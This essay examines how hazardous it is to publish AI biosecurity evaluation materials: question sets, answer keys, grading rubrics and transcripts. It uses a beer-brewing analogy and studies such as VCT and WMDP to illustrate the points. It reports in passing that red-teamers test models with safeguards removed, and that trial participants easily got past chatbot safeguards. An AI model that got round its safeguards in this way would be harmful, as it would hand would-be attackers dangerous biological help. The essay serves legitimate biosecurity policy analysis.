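# How hazardous AI biosecurity evaluation materials are to publish

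## What biosecurity evaluations contain and why parts are withheld

Biosecurity evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause biological harm, especially by making or spreading a dangerous pathogen. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text, including scientific papers. Developers run these tests before they release a model, often with outside specialists, and publish the scores in a system card or model card, but they publish much less of the tests themselves.

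Biosecurity evaluations exist because a lack of expertise has long been a barrier for people who might want to start an outbreak. Laboratory work often goes wrong, and a beginner without a teacher may never find out why. A model that patiently answers questions at a specialist's level could take the teacher's place. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews the biology tests of eight AI companies and describes what can follow from them. For example, Anthropic put stricter protections around its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds.

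### Question sets, uplift trials and red-teaming

In a question set, or benchmark, testers put the same questions to every model and mark the answers against a key, usually by machine, so scores are easy to compare. A prominent one in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It began with 322 questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 279 for the July 2026 version. The questions concern laboratory procedures and what to do when they fail. The question writers leave out explicitly hazardous material, but the test is still hard. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas, according to Ho and Berg.

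Other sets vary in how directly they deal with dangerous material. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 publicly available multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, many of which struck Ho and Berg as science-quiz material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test concentrates on organisms that biosecurity experts picked for their potential use in weapons. Newer sets are often published only as a sample, with access to the rest restricted. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) releases two example tasks and keeps the full set of 107 under restricted access, which it describes as accepted practice in biosecurity research.

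Uplift trials measure how much better people perform a task with a given aid than people who lack it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices question sets and computer-based tasks. Some novices could use several AI models, and others had web search only (the internet-only group). Accuracy was about 5% in the internet-only group and over 17% with the models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that used harmless materials to model the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was whether participants finished the core sequence of tasks, and the models made no significant difference to it. In the assisted group 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Such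 trials are expensive and can easily be too small. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had too few participants to yield a statistically significant result.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and look for the most dangerous help it will give. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommended this alongside more structured tests, and cited OpenAI's checks on GPT-4 as a prototype. A red team may produce no score, only conversations and the experts' opinions of them. Testers often use a non-public version of the model that has no refusal training or filters, because they want to know what an attacker would get after defeating those safeguards. The conversations can therefore contain answers that the public version would refuse to give.

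### The materials, shown on a batch of beer

"Evaluation materials" here covers four things: the questions or tasks, the answer keys, the grading rubrics and the model transcripts. A stalled home brew shows how they differ. Brewers track fermentation by specific gravity, a measure of dissolved sugar that falls as yeast turns sugar into alcohol. A test question might run:

> A pale ale began at a gravity of 1.060 and should finish near 1.012. On day ten, its gravity is 1.030 and has not changed for three days. The cellar has cooled from 19 °C to 13 °C. Which of these should the brewer do? (a) Add sugar. (b) Warm the vessel to about 20 °C and swirl it gently. (c) Shake the vessel hard to let air in. (d) If nothing changes in three more days, add fresh yeast that is already fermenting.

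The answer key is "b and d". Someone who has never brewed learns a little from the question alone: that fermentations stall, that gravity should be monitored, and that cold may be involved. The options also narrow the possible actions to four. With the key, this reader knows which two to take, but not why.

Now take away the options and ask what the brewer should do, in what order. Graders then need a rubric, the list of points they look for in an open-ended answer, with the score for each. At one point apiece:

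1. Checks the reading with a hydrometer, since alcohol makes a refractometer read too high.
2. Names the cold cellar as the likely cause, because chilled yeast goes dormant and sinks.
3. Warms the vessel to about 20 °C and swirls it to lift the yeast.
4. Keeps air out, which would stale the beer at this stage.
5. Waits about three days before adding fresh yeast, and gets that yeast fermenting first.

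This is much more useful than the key. It includes the order of work, the cause, a common beginner's mistake, and a quirk of the instrument that could mean the beer finished days ago and needs no fixing. A novice could follow it as a set of instructions, even though nobody wrote it as one.

A transcript is the full record of what testers asked a model and what it replied. Suppose the model attributes the problem to cold and advises warming the vessel, swirling it without splashing, and adding a packet of dry yeast that same evening. The tester asks what to do if the new yeast does nothing. The model replies that dry yeast struggles in beer that already contains alcohol, and explains how to wake the yeast in a jar of boiled and cooled malt extract until it foams. The grader gives three points out of five because the model did not question the reading or advise waiting before adding yeast.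 A novice would learn from this transcript how to get fresh yeast fermenting, a step that the key and the rubric call for but do not explain, and would get an idea of which follow-up questions produce useful answers. The novice would also pick up the bad advice to add yeast the same evening, and could not tell it was bad unless the transcript included the grader's marks.

No document in the set conveys how gentle "gently" is or what healthy foam looks like. This is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is seldom written down and that people usually learn by doing. Some of it does get written down eventually. The refractometer's quirk, for example, may have been known only to brewers until someone put it in a rubric. Ho and Berg distinguish hand skills, which a written test can hardly capture, from other unwritten knowledge, which it can. VCT targets the second kind, with questions meant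 to have no answers on the internet.

Redaction, which means publishing a document with chosen details removed, is an option between printing a test item in full and withholding it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, includes an invented example in which bracketed notes replace the pathogen, the modification and roughly a thousand words of procedure, while the structure of the task and its difficulty ranking stay visible. If the beer rubric were redacted in the same way, with the temperatures, the instrument and the waiting time removed, an outsider could still judge how demanding the test was, but a brewer would have to guess the missing details.

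### Hazard, compared with what?

An information hazard, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk of harm from spreading true information. McCaslin and colleagues give examples that include detailed accounts of how to carry out a critical part of an attack, and details of specific pathogens that are not widely known. As worded, the first example would cover even a procedure found in any university library, while the second covers only what is not already widely known. A related worry is attention hazard, the risk that publishing something will alert attackers to an option they had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their main result carries this risk because it shows that novices can get expert help from a chatbot. They still published it, without operational detail, reasoning that concealment would hold back safeguards.

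The marginal hazard of a published test, meaning the harm that publication adds to what people could already do without it, matters more than whether the test is dangerous in itself. Suppose 10 in 100 novice brewers can rescue a failing batch of beer with web search, and 14 can with web search plus the published rubric. The rubric then adds four successes per hundred. If everyone also had a good chatbot, perhaps 30 would succeed with or without the rubric, so publishing it would add nothing. Marginal hazard therefore depends on the baseline, which is what one assumes an attacker already has, either the scientific literature alone or the literature plus public AI models. Severity matters too, because four more successes per hundred would be minor in brewing but serious among people trying to start an epidemic.

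Much of the disagreement about publication is over how much help a would-be attacker could already get without the published material, and the higher estimates are hard to dismiss. In a trial by Zhang and colleagues that used commercial models from 2025, 89.6% of the participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

Developers and evaluators also keep tests private for reasons unrelated to attackers, so the fact that a test is private is weak evidence that its contents are dangerous. Published questions end up in the training data for later models, which may then pass the test from memory. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) advised keeping some tests private for this reason. People can find published questions too. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few novices came across questions from two public sets in full online, and the researchers stopped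 collecting data on one of the sets early. Some material is withheld for commercial reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, mentions proprietary data alongside dangerous data among the things to withhold. Sometimes no reason is stated. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board weigh the ethical risks of publishing their trial, and they made the analysis plan and code public. They also recorded participants' conversations with the models, but their data statement does not list these records or explain their omission.

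### The dispute

One side argues that the content is already public and that secrecy mainly prevents checking. Test writers draw on published protocols and everyday laboratory experience, so on this view an attacker able to use a rubric could find the same facts elsewhere or ask a chatbot for them. Readers of a system card, however, must take the developer's word. Ho and Berg give the example of an Anthropic uplift trial that set one of its danger thresholds at five times an internet-only baseline of 25%. Outsiders cannot interpret the resulting 125% without the rubric or even the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that some of the withholding protects against misuse but think this is "unlikely to be the full story", and it is hard to see how a score range could help an attacker. Secrecy also affects policy work. A mentor quoted in the forum post *How can we improve Infohazard Governance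 in EA Biosecurity?* complained that advocates of biosecurity measures cannot fully disclose their reasoning.

Others argue that a test can be more useful to an attacker than the papers it draws on, because experts have already picked out what matters and checked it. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, warned that an ordinary answer key on bioterrorism would amount to "a veritable compendium", in effect a public FAQ. He proposed publishing the answers in a scrambled form that lets people check whether an answer is correct without revealing it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* counts test sets as hazardous partly because others could train their own models on them. Still, one of the specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* thinks the field underestimates bad actors and has to discuss the threats, while taking great care not to give out recipes or step-by-step descriptions.

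No published study has directly measured how hazardous it is to publish an evaluation. Researchers could easily run such an experiment with beer brewing by giving one group of novices web search, giving another web search and the rubric, and counting the batches each group rescued. Running it with a real weapon as the goal would be unethical, and nobody can count the attacks that withholding a rubric has prevented. Uplift trials are the closest evidence, but they vary people's access to a model rather than to the evaluation materials. The Frontier Model Forum based its advice on expert discussions and expects to revise it as research on these hazards appears.

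The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can compare a test's contents with the open literature to help judge whether it holds anything new. Controlled experiments show what people and models achieve once they have the relevant text, though the experiments use stand-in tasks. Other evidence comes from cases in which developers showed or withheld model transcripts, and from older records of disputes over publishing risky biology and of what known attackers read and used. The last source is the judgement of the experts who decide what to publish. They have often seen the withheld material, but outsiders can seldom check their reasoning.

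## What could make a published test dangerous: the theoretical arguments

A published test could help an attacker in several different ways, and evidence against one may not apply to the others. Most of the theory comes from older debates about biology papers, so it needs some adapting before it applies to tests of AI models.

### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies dangerous information partly by its form. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop without further help, as physicists did with the idea of a fission bomb. An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas and data are already public, because an adversary has many possible ways to do harm, and pointing out the most promising ones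 shortens the search.

The beer materials include harmless versions of all three. The rubric's temperature and waiting time are data. The question contains the idea that a cold cellar can stall a fermentation. By choosing stalled fermentations over other brewing problems, the tester also draws attention to them. Deleting the numbers from the rubric would remove only the data.

Bricman faced the same difficulty with his proposal to publish answers in scrambled form. The questions stay readable, and he conceded that they could draw attention to particular topics and that obvious concealment might make people more eager to uncover the answers. As one remedy, he considered adding low-stakes questions as false leads, but this would weaken the measurement. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while missing every question that matters.

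Bostrom had a similar worry about secrecy in general, that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. This seems less of a problem for a developer that routinely withholds all its rubrics than for one that publishes nine and withholds the tenth.

Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, offered rules of thumb for judging this in biology. They consider information highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that people can already get from widely available sources. If a harmful project needs several pieces of information, any one piece matters less when many others are still unknown. The piece that is hardest to discover matters most, and it may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result.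 Information that can replace something else an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment, may also be especially hazardous.

### The overcaution argument

The case that evaluators withhold too much has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The facts in evaluation materials are already available from papers, textbooks and public AI models.
2. What mainly stops would-be attackers is a lack of hands-on skill, which no document can supply.
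3. Publishing the materials would therefore raise an attacker's chance of success by almost nothing.
4. Withholding them has real costs, because outsiders cannot check the tests or learn from them.
5. So developers and evaluators should publish most of what they now withhold.

An anonymous specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours presented a version of the first three steps as a dilemma. The specialist argued that an adversary who can exploit advances in biotechnology can probably read the relevant literature too, while someone without the knowledge or skills will find it very hard to use a new idea. This was a defense of discussing vulnerabilities openly, which is a milder step than publishing a rubric.

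The dilemma leaves out people with intermediate skills. A biology graduate who has never grown a virus may be unable to write a sound plan but able to follow one. Lewis and colleagues thought the number of such people should affect what gets published. Sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already. But if they are many and unsophisticated, most of them might never discover it on their own.

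Premise 2 may also put too much weight on hand skills. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists do not seem to consider these skills much more important than the other obstacles. Ho and Berg also mention the need for a well-equipped laboratory. This does little to weaken the overcaution argument, since a rubric cannot supply a laboratory either. But for people who already have access to one, information may be a larger share of what they lack.

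The drawbacks in premise 4 go beyond having to trust a developer's word. Another of the specialists interviewed by 80,000 Hours suspected that people's threat models, their accounts of who might attack and how, contain severe mistakes that nobody can point out because too few people have seen the details. In the forum post *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish described how silence can let dangerous work continue. In one of their invented examples, a researcher keeps quiet about a bacterium that often escapes from laboratories, and others then study it with lax containment. Similarly, in AI testing, several developers could each create the same flawed rubric because none has seen the others' versions.

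### Gathering facts and checking plans

Critics of premise 1 reply that finding each fact is only part of the work. The instructions for a dangerous procedure may be scattered across papers and websites, and most people could never assemble them. An experienced virologist who was always on call could talk a beginner through the procedure. Aggregation, which means gathering scattered public facts in one place and selecting, ordering and checking them, would give a beginner some of the same help.

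Suppose a beer recipe has ten steps, and a web search turns up three plausible instructions for each step, only one of them right. A brewer who can see after each step whether it worked needs at most 30 tries to find the right instructions, but one who learns only from the finished beer faces 59,049 possible combinations (3^10). A published list of the right instructions would save the first brewer some trouble, but the second would probably fail without it.

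Scientists have already gathered much of this information, however, in review articles and laboratory manuals, and public AI models will now summarize it on request. Many tests are also poor collections of instructions. WMDP, for instance, consists of separate multiple-choice questions that are not arranged as a procedure. Aggregation is a better reason to withhold the rubric for a long task that runs from planning to finished product, because whoever wrote the rubric had to choose and order the steps.

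A rubric could also help someone who already has a plan. Chatbots can give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones, so a novice with five conflicting plans may not know which to trust. Scoring all five against an expert's rubric would narrow them down.

It is hard to prevent this while publishing a usable answer key. Bricman's proposed scrambled answers are hashes, which anyone can compute from an answer but nobody can feasibly reverse. A guesser can still hash candidates until one matches, so Bricman suggested a slow hash that takes one processor core about a minute. This would protect an obscure chemical name quite well. But the beer question has four options, any number of which may be right, so there are only 15 possible answers, and a single core could try them all in about 15 minutes. Bricman acknowledged that an attacker could have a language model rank the guesses first,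 and that confirming a good guess would have some value. His method also does not suit open-ended answers, because two correct answers in different words produce different hashes.

An attacker gains more from checking a plan against a rubric when the plan closely matches the task the testers set. A rubric for beer, for example, is little use to someone whose cider smells of rotten eggs. An attacker can also compare answers from several chatbots, or ask one to criticise another's plan. Those checks are less reliable than an expert's, but they can be applied to the attacker's own plan.

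### Failures and obstacles

Scientists usually publish the version of an experiment that worked. They seldom describe the failed attempts or how they recognised a failure, and a good troubleshooting question is about those things. If practical know-how is what attackers lack (premise 2), the most hazardous sentence in the document may be one in which an expert writes some of it down. Lewis and colleagues described the scarcity of such knowledge in the scientific literature as a possible barrier to misuse, and tests such as VCT collect this kind of knowledge.

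This is the most serious of the objections, because it rests on the same premise about skill but leads to the opposite conclusion. However, it applies only to know-how that can be put into words. A rubric also covers only a few of the faults that can occur, and it helps an attacker only if they run into one of those. A chatbot can respond to whatever has gone wrong, and Ho and Berg reported that by 2025 models had outscored the experts on VCT. The published answers should therefore add little for troubleshooting questions that public models answer well, but the objection still fully applies to questions the models get wrong.

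Even if a developer removes every answer and publishes only the structure of a test, the sections may follow the stages of a project in order, and the points for each may reveal which stages the experts consider hard. If the developer also publishes a model's score for every stage, readers can see where they would still need a human expert. Crawford and colleagues gave a reason to take such outlines seriously: biosecurity researchers are likely to come up with more ideas than the people they worry about, because they are often better educated or more creative, and probably far more numerous. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, although it says this may depend on the results.

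Much depends on whether a test reveals a new route to misuse. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (2024), Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage newcomers to the field from brainstorming about biological attacks, but they list public methods of measuring what chatbots know about classic biological weapons among the topics that seem safe to discuss. They also judged the published red-teaming they knew of to be fairly responsible, partly because it dealt with known routes to misuse. They were warier of anything about models' ability to propose new weapons. On that view, the structure of a test reveals little if it is based on a well-documented historical programme, but could reveal a lot if it is based on an attack its designers devised.

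### Reuse by other models

Someone could paste a published rubric into a chatbot and ask it to explain each point, or use the rubric to train a model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, so the trainer needs a way to score them, and a rubric with points provides one. Bricman considered the argument that a model trained this way would be more dangerous than the answer key, since it would be a more general tool than a public FAQ. Partial scores are especially useful because the trainer can reward an answer worth three points over one worth two. With Bricman's hashes, the trainer could find out only whether an answer was entirely right, and checking would be slow.

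Few attackers could train a model, and those who could might well write their own questions. A few hundred test items are also a small amount of training material. A chatbot that can expand a rubric's five terse points into full instructions must already contain most of the information it adds. Accidental reuse may be a more likely problem than deliberate misuse, since a published rubric could end up in the training data of a model whose makers had tried to leave hazardous biology out.

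Defenders can reuse test materials too. SecureBio released *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse the right requests, to help developers block the "tiny fraction" of biological information that could lead to catastrophe and leave the rest open.

### How much could a small chance matter?

Premise 3 says that publication would raise an attacker's chance of success by almost nothing. Even if that is true, the harm could be large when success would be a catastrophe. The marginal hazard of releasing a document is roughly:

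> attempts × (chance of success with release − chance without) × loss per success

In an invented example, ten groups attempt an attack over some period. Each has a 0.10% chance of success without the document and a 0.11% chance with it, and a successful attack kills a million people. Releasing the document then adds 10 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths. The document would almost certainly make no difference, and the average is 1,000 because of the rare cases in which it causes an attack to succeed.

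No trial could realistically detect such an effect. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of noticing a real difference (the trial's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). With p₀ and p₁ as the success rates without and with the document, the number of people needed in each group is about:

> (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

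The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Distinguishing success rates of 0.10% and 0.11% would take about 1.6 million people per group. An easier stand-in task would require fewer, but if the document raised success on it from 10% to 11%, the trial would still need nearly 15,000 people per group. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. A trial that finds no effect can therefore rule out a large benefit to attackers but not a smaller one that would still matter.

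Expert scoring is also too coarse to distinguish small differences in risk. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), the research organisation RAND proposes rating the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales and combining them in a grid. Probabilities of 0.10% and 0.11% would almost certainly get the same score.

But the 1,000 deaths depend entirely on the numbers that went in, and other numbers are just as easy to defend.

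| Change to the invented case | Expected deaths added by release |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 |
| Only one of the ten groups finds and uses the document | 100 |
| Public AI models already provide 99% of the extra help | 10 |
| A successful attack kills 100 people | 0.1 |
| All three changes together | 0.0001 |

Some kinds of attack would do far more harm than others if they succeeded. Lewis and colleagues contrasted a toxin, which they thought could at worst become a new weapon of terror, with a modified virus that could threaten civilisation. A rubric about such a toxin could contain more practical detail than one about such a virus and still be much less hazardous.

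Publication could also change the number of attempts. If it prompts one more group to try, expected deaths rise from 10,000 (ten groups at 0.10%) to 12,100 (eleven at 0.11%). The extra group accounts for more of that increase than the help given to the original ten. Publication could also deter people. One specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought that exciting stories about weapons made in garages inspire attackers, and that an honest account of the expense, the delays and the risk of getting caught would discourage them. If a published test deterred just one of the ten groups, expected deaths would fall to 9,900 even though the other nine had become better at it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the total could go up or down.

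The calculation should also include the benefits of release. In the original case, release raises expected deaths from 10,000 to 11,000, so it would not increase expected deaths overall if it also led to defences that cut the risk by about 9%. Openness could contribute to such defences. The Frontier Model Forum expects greater transparency to help other researchers replicate and compare studies. Outsiders who could read a rubric might notice that it rewards the wrong things, and a developer who had wrongly judged a model safe might then strengthen its protections. Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that warnings about specific biological threats usually bring such benefits, because a weakness in human immunity is far harder to fix than a weakness in software. They partly exempt red-teaming of AI models, because a developer can directly change a model in response to a finding. But the developer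 can also do this after a private report, so the benefit does not always require publication.

Publishing a single harmless example question would provide some of the benefit of publishing a whole test, at very little risk. It would help outside reviewers see how the test relates to a real threat, with much less risk of spoiling the test than publishing the whole set. Together with the range of possible scores, it might give reviewers much of what they need, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found no example questions in any of the developers' reports it examined.

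Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. Someone who is 90% sure that a rubric is harmless, but sees a 10% chance that it would add 10,000 expected deaths, should still count it as adding 1,000 expected deaths. The same reasoning applies to benefits, so even a small chance that outside scrutiny would expose a badly mistaken safety judgement has a high expected value. Lewis and colleagues also say that information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable.

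### What the attacker already has

Every figure for "chance without release" assumes a baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines baseline cybersecurity risk as the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI, and marginal risk as the risk added when they all use it fully. That baseline is sensible for measuring what AI contributes to crime, but it would exaggerate the hazard of publishing a test, because an attacker who could read the test could also use a chatbot. A good troubleshooting rubric may add a lot to the literature alone, but if the baseline also includes public models, the rubric adds only what they cannot or will not provide.

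The trial by Zhang and colleagues suggested that safeguards narrow this second baseline less than one might expect, and *BioTIER* says that some models freely provide high-risk information.

The difference between the baselines matters most for transcripts. If testers questioned a model that anyone can use, an attacker should be able to recover most of a transcript's substance, though not its exact wording, by asking the same questions. Publication adds the testers' choice of follow-up questions, any trick they used to get round a refusal, and the marks that separate good answers from bad ones. An editor could cut all three and leave the model's replies in place.

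A transcript from a model without safeguards is different because outsiders cannot query the model. If the model is also more capable than any public model, the transcript may contain answers an attacker could not get elsewhere. The transcript's marginal hazard is then the gap between those answers and the best answers public models will give, and this gap narrows as public models improve.

Bakerlee and Alexanian worked through an invented example of how early disclosure could add risk. In it, a new weapon design accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over 30 years, and others would rediscover and widely discuss it after 10 years if it were not published now. Publishing it today lengthens the world's exposure from 20 years to 30, so the risk from that design grows by half. They call this 2.5 percentage points of extra risk, but it is 2.5% of the total risk. If the 30-year risk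 of a catastrophe were 10%, publication would raise it to 10.25%.

The same logic applies to a withheld transcript. If the ten attempts in the invented case come one a year, and public models can match the transcript after a year, only the first attempt benefits from early release, and the expected deaths fall from 1,000 to 100. If public models took five years to match it, the figure would be 500. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn against assuming that others will soon reveal the same thing, noting that Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. Crawford and colleagues add that harmless information can become dangerous later, when a technique gets cheaper or easier, and by then nobody can take it back.

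People write the questions, keys and rubrics, so an evaluator can't get the originals by querying a model. The evaluator can still compare them with the second baseline by asking several public models to do the task and write a rubric for it, then having an expert check for anything important that the models missed. Publishing points that every model supplied would add little, but the points that all the models missed need the most care, and they are often the ones that evaluators most want to keep for testing the next model.

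## Whether the tests contain anything the literature lacks

Ho and Berg reviewed developers' model cards in 2025 and found that the three publicly described biology benchmarks that appeared most often were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and VCT. WMDP's biology questions draw on published papers and LAB-Bench's troubleshooting questions on public laboratory protocols, but many of VCT's come from problems virologists had in their own experiments. An answer key to WMDP or LAB-Bench would therefore mostly repeat what is already in print, while a key to VCT might not.

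### A test made for release

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that private tests were holding back research on safer models, and they designed WMDP for public release. They sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, from general biology to instructions for making a weapon. WMDP's questions cover only the middle level, which is knowledge that leads to, is close to, or is part of the dangerous kind.

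If the secret were a brewery's ale recipe, the bottom level would include the fact that yeast makes alcohol, and the middle level would include how ale yeasts behave at different temperatures. A model that knows nothing about ale yeasts is unlikely to know the recipe, so testers can learn something about whether a model knows the recipe without publishing any of it.

Before the release, experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped these immediately. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped the team check the set against US export rules. The team removed 122 biology questions as sensitive and published 1,273.

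Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B, a small, openly available model, on the 122 private questions. It did about as well on them as on the published biology questions, where it got 63.7% right and guessing would get 25%. If the answers had been missing from public text, a small model trained largely on such text should have done worse on the private questions. The experts therefore probably withheld many of them because of their topics, even though the facts were already public. This evidence is thin, because with only 122 questions chance could shift the score by eight or nine points in either direction, and because a model may recognise the right answer among four options without being able to produce it.

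This fits Ho and Berg's impression that many WMDP questions belong in a science quiz. They thought this might be because the test was also meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. In one such experiment, Li and colleagues cut Zephyr-7B's score on the published biology questions to 31.2%, while its score on a general knowledge test dropped only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its score on the private questions also fell, so other researchers could do such work without seeing the sensitive material. But Li and colleagues say the published questions also test some tacit knowledge, including how to troubleshoot experiments.

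WMDP has been public since March 2024. Even if nobody has misused it since then, that would be weak evidence that releasing it was safe. If the release caused one extra attack every 50 years on average, the chance of seeing no such attack in the first two and three-quarter years would be about 95%, compared with 100% if the release were harmless. A record with no attacks would be stronger evidence against frequent misuse, because at one extra attack a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 6%. But it would only be evidence against misuse that somebody would notice. Reading a set of questions leaves little trace, and investigators may never hear about a failed attempt or learn what the person had read.

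Publishers also can't take back questions they have released. The Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark* describes an earlier version with 4,157 questions, nearly 500 more than the current one. Anyone who downloaded the earlier version still has the questions that were later cut, whatever the reason for cutting them.

### Errors planted in public protocols

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether models would make useful research assistants in biology. For its ProtocolQA section, the question writers introduced errors into public protocols and asked what had gone wrong. For example, a question about brewing might start from a guide that says to cool the unfermented beer to 20 °C before adding yeast. The writer would change this to 60 °C, which would kill the yeast, and ask why the beer never fermented. The correct answer would be that the beer should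 have been cooled to 20 °C, as the original guide says.

Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker can get the correct protocol, which makes it unclear what a good score on ProtocolQA means. For the same reason, the answer key is nearly harmless. It might show readers which steps must be done exactly, since question writers have to choose changes to the protocol that spoil the result. But LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, covers general laboratory work, and its designers did not set out to test risky biology.

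Models have largely caught up with people on this test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who took part in the VCT work, reports a score of 78% for OpenAI's o3 and an average of 79% for human experts. The successor described in *LABBench2* (2026) is harder because it uses longer and more complex protocols and sometimes requires the model to find the error in a PDF of the published document. The correct text is still in the original.

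### Questions that virologists could not look up

According to AI Frontiers, 57 virologists helped develop VCT and based many of its questions on niche practical problems from their own experiments. The experts who averaged 22.1% could search the internet and answered questions from their own specialties that they had not written or reviewed.

The test-takers' score is the best evidence in any of the question sets that the literature doesn't already contain everything. They knew the vocabulary, could read the papers and knew where to look, but still failed on nearly four in five questions. A novice would probably do worse, because searching for an answer requires some idea of what might be wrong.

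But a low score can have other causes. An expert answering a batch of questions may spend only a few minutes on each, while an attacker with a single failed experiment could read about it for weeks. Strict scoring could also lower the average. On some SecureBio questions, test-takers get credit only if they select every correct option, as with the answer "b and d" to the beer question. A brewer who judges each of those four options correctly 70% of the time would get the question right only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Someone with fairly good knowledge can therefore score near 22%.

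Experts may also disagree with the answer key, because laboratories differ and one virologist's fix may not work elsewhere. But high scores would be unlikely if the key were mostly arbitrary, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61%. Models sometimes pick up clues from the wording of a question, but the model also scored about 61% on an updated version that SecureBio wrote to be more resistant to shortcuts.

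Images do not seem to explain the experts' low scores either. They are awkward to describe to a search engine, and 172 questions in the 279-question version of VCT need them, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an expert average of 21.1% for the text-only questions, almost the same as for the whole test.

Experts also miss things that are in print. They average 60% on WMDP, according to AI Frontiers, even though the test's biology questions draw on published papers. The VCT result is therefore stronger evidence that the answers are hard to find than that they are unpublished. Models learn mostly from text, so a model score of 61% also suggests that much of the necessary knowledge is written down somewhere, perhaps as scattered remarks or as general principles from which a model can work out the answer. But developers may also have trained their models on unpublished expert material,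 in which case the scores would be weaker evidence about the literature.

### Searching for the answers first

Researchers could partly settle whether a test contains anything the literature lacks by searching for each answer before they accept a question. A team at two companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, did something similar for the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of 1,010 open-ended questions and instructions.

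*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf et al., 2025) describes how specialists and non-specialists wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team cut these to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions about terrorism in general, and questions that people could easily answer without AI. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn et al., 2025) describes the next stage, in which the team generated more than 7,000 candidate items for the test and cut them to 1,010, partly by assessing whether a good answer from a model would indicate real uplift.

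The team also recorded why each of the remaining questions was hard to answer by ordinary search. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, list four reasons:

- The information was possibly not on the web.
- The question was too complex for simple searches and needed further analysis.
- The information was probably available, but finding all of it could take hours.
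- Search returned a wrong answer.

Only the first reason suggests that the literature lacks anything, and the team was unsure even of that. The others concern the work of gathering, combining and checking public facts. A question can pass a strict search test even if its answer consists entirely of published facts, so passing is a poor sign that the answer is new. It is a better measure of how much work an attacker would save if someone else had already put the facts together.

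In a pilot, the team gave the questions to a leading AI model with its normal safeguards on. The model refused 8.1% of them, and experts rated its answers to the rest. Accuracy averaged 7.3 out of 10 and completeness 4.8 out of 10. Novelty averaged 1.6 out of 5, where 1 means exact repetition of existing facts or ideas and 2 means mostly repetition, with some novelty in the presentation. The experts therefore found little new in the answers, even though the questions had been hard to search for.

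A complete answer might still have contained something new. A model that knows only public facts will leave out unpublished ones, and the ratings weakly suggest that this happened. Where the information was possibly not on the web, 34.3% of the answers scored at least 6 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 42.5% to 44.2% in the other three groups. Accuracy was about the same in all four. The difference in completeness is small, and the experts graded from their own knowledge without an answer key, but it is what one would expect if a minority of the questions go beyond the literature.

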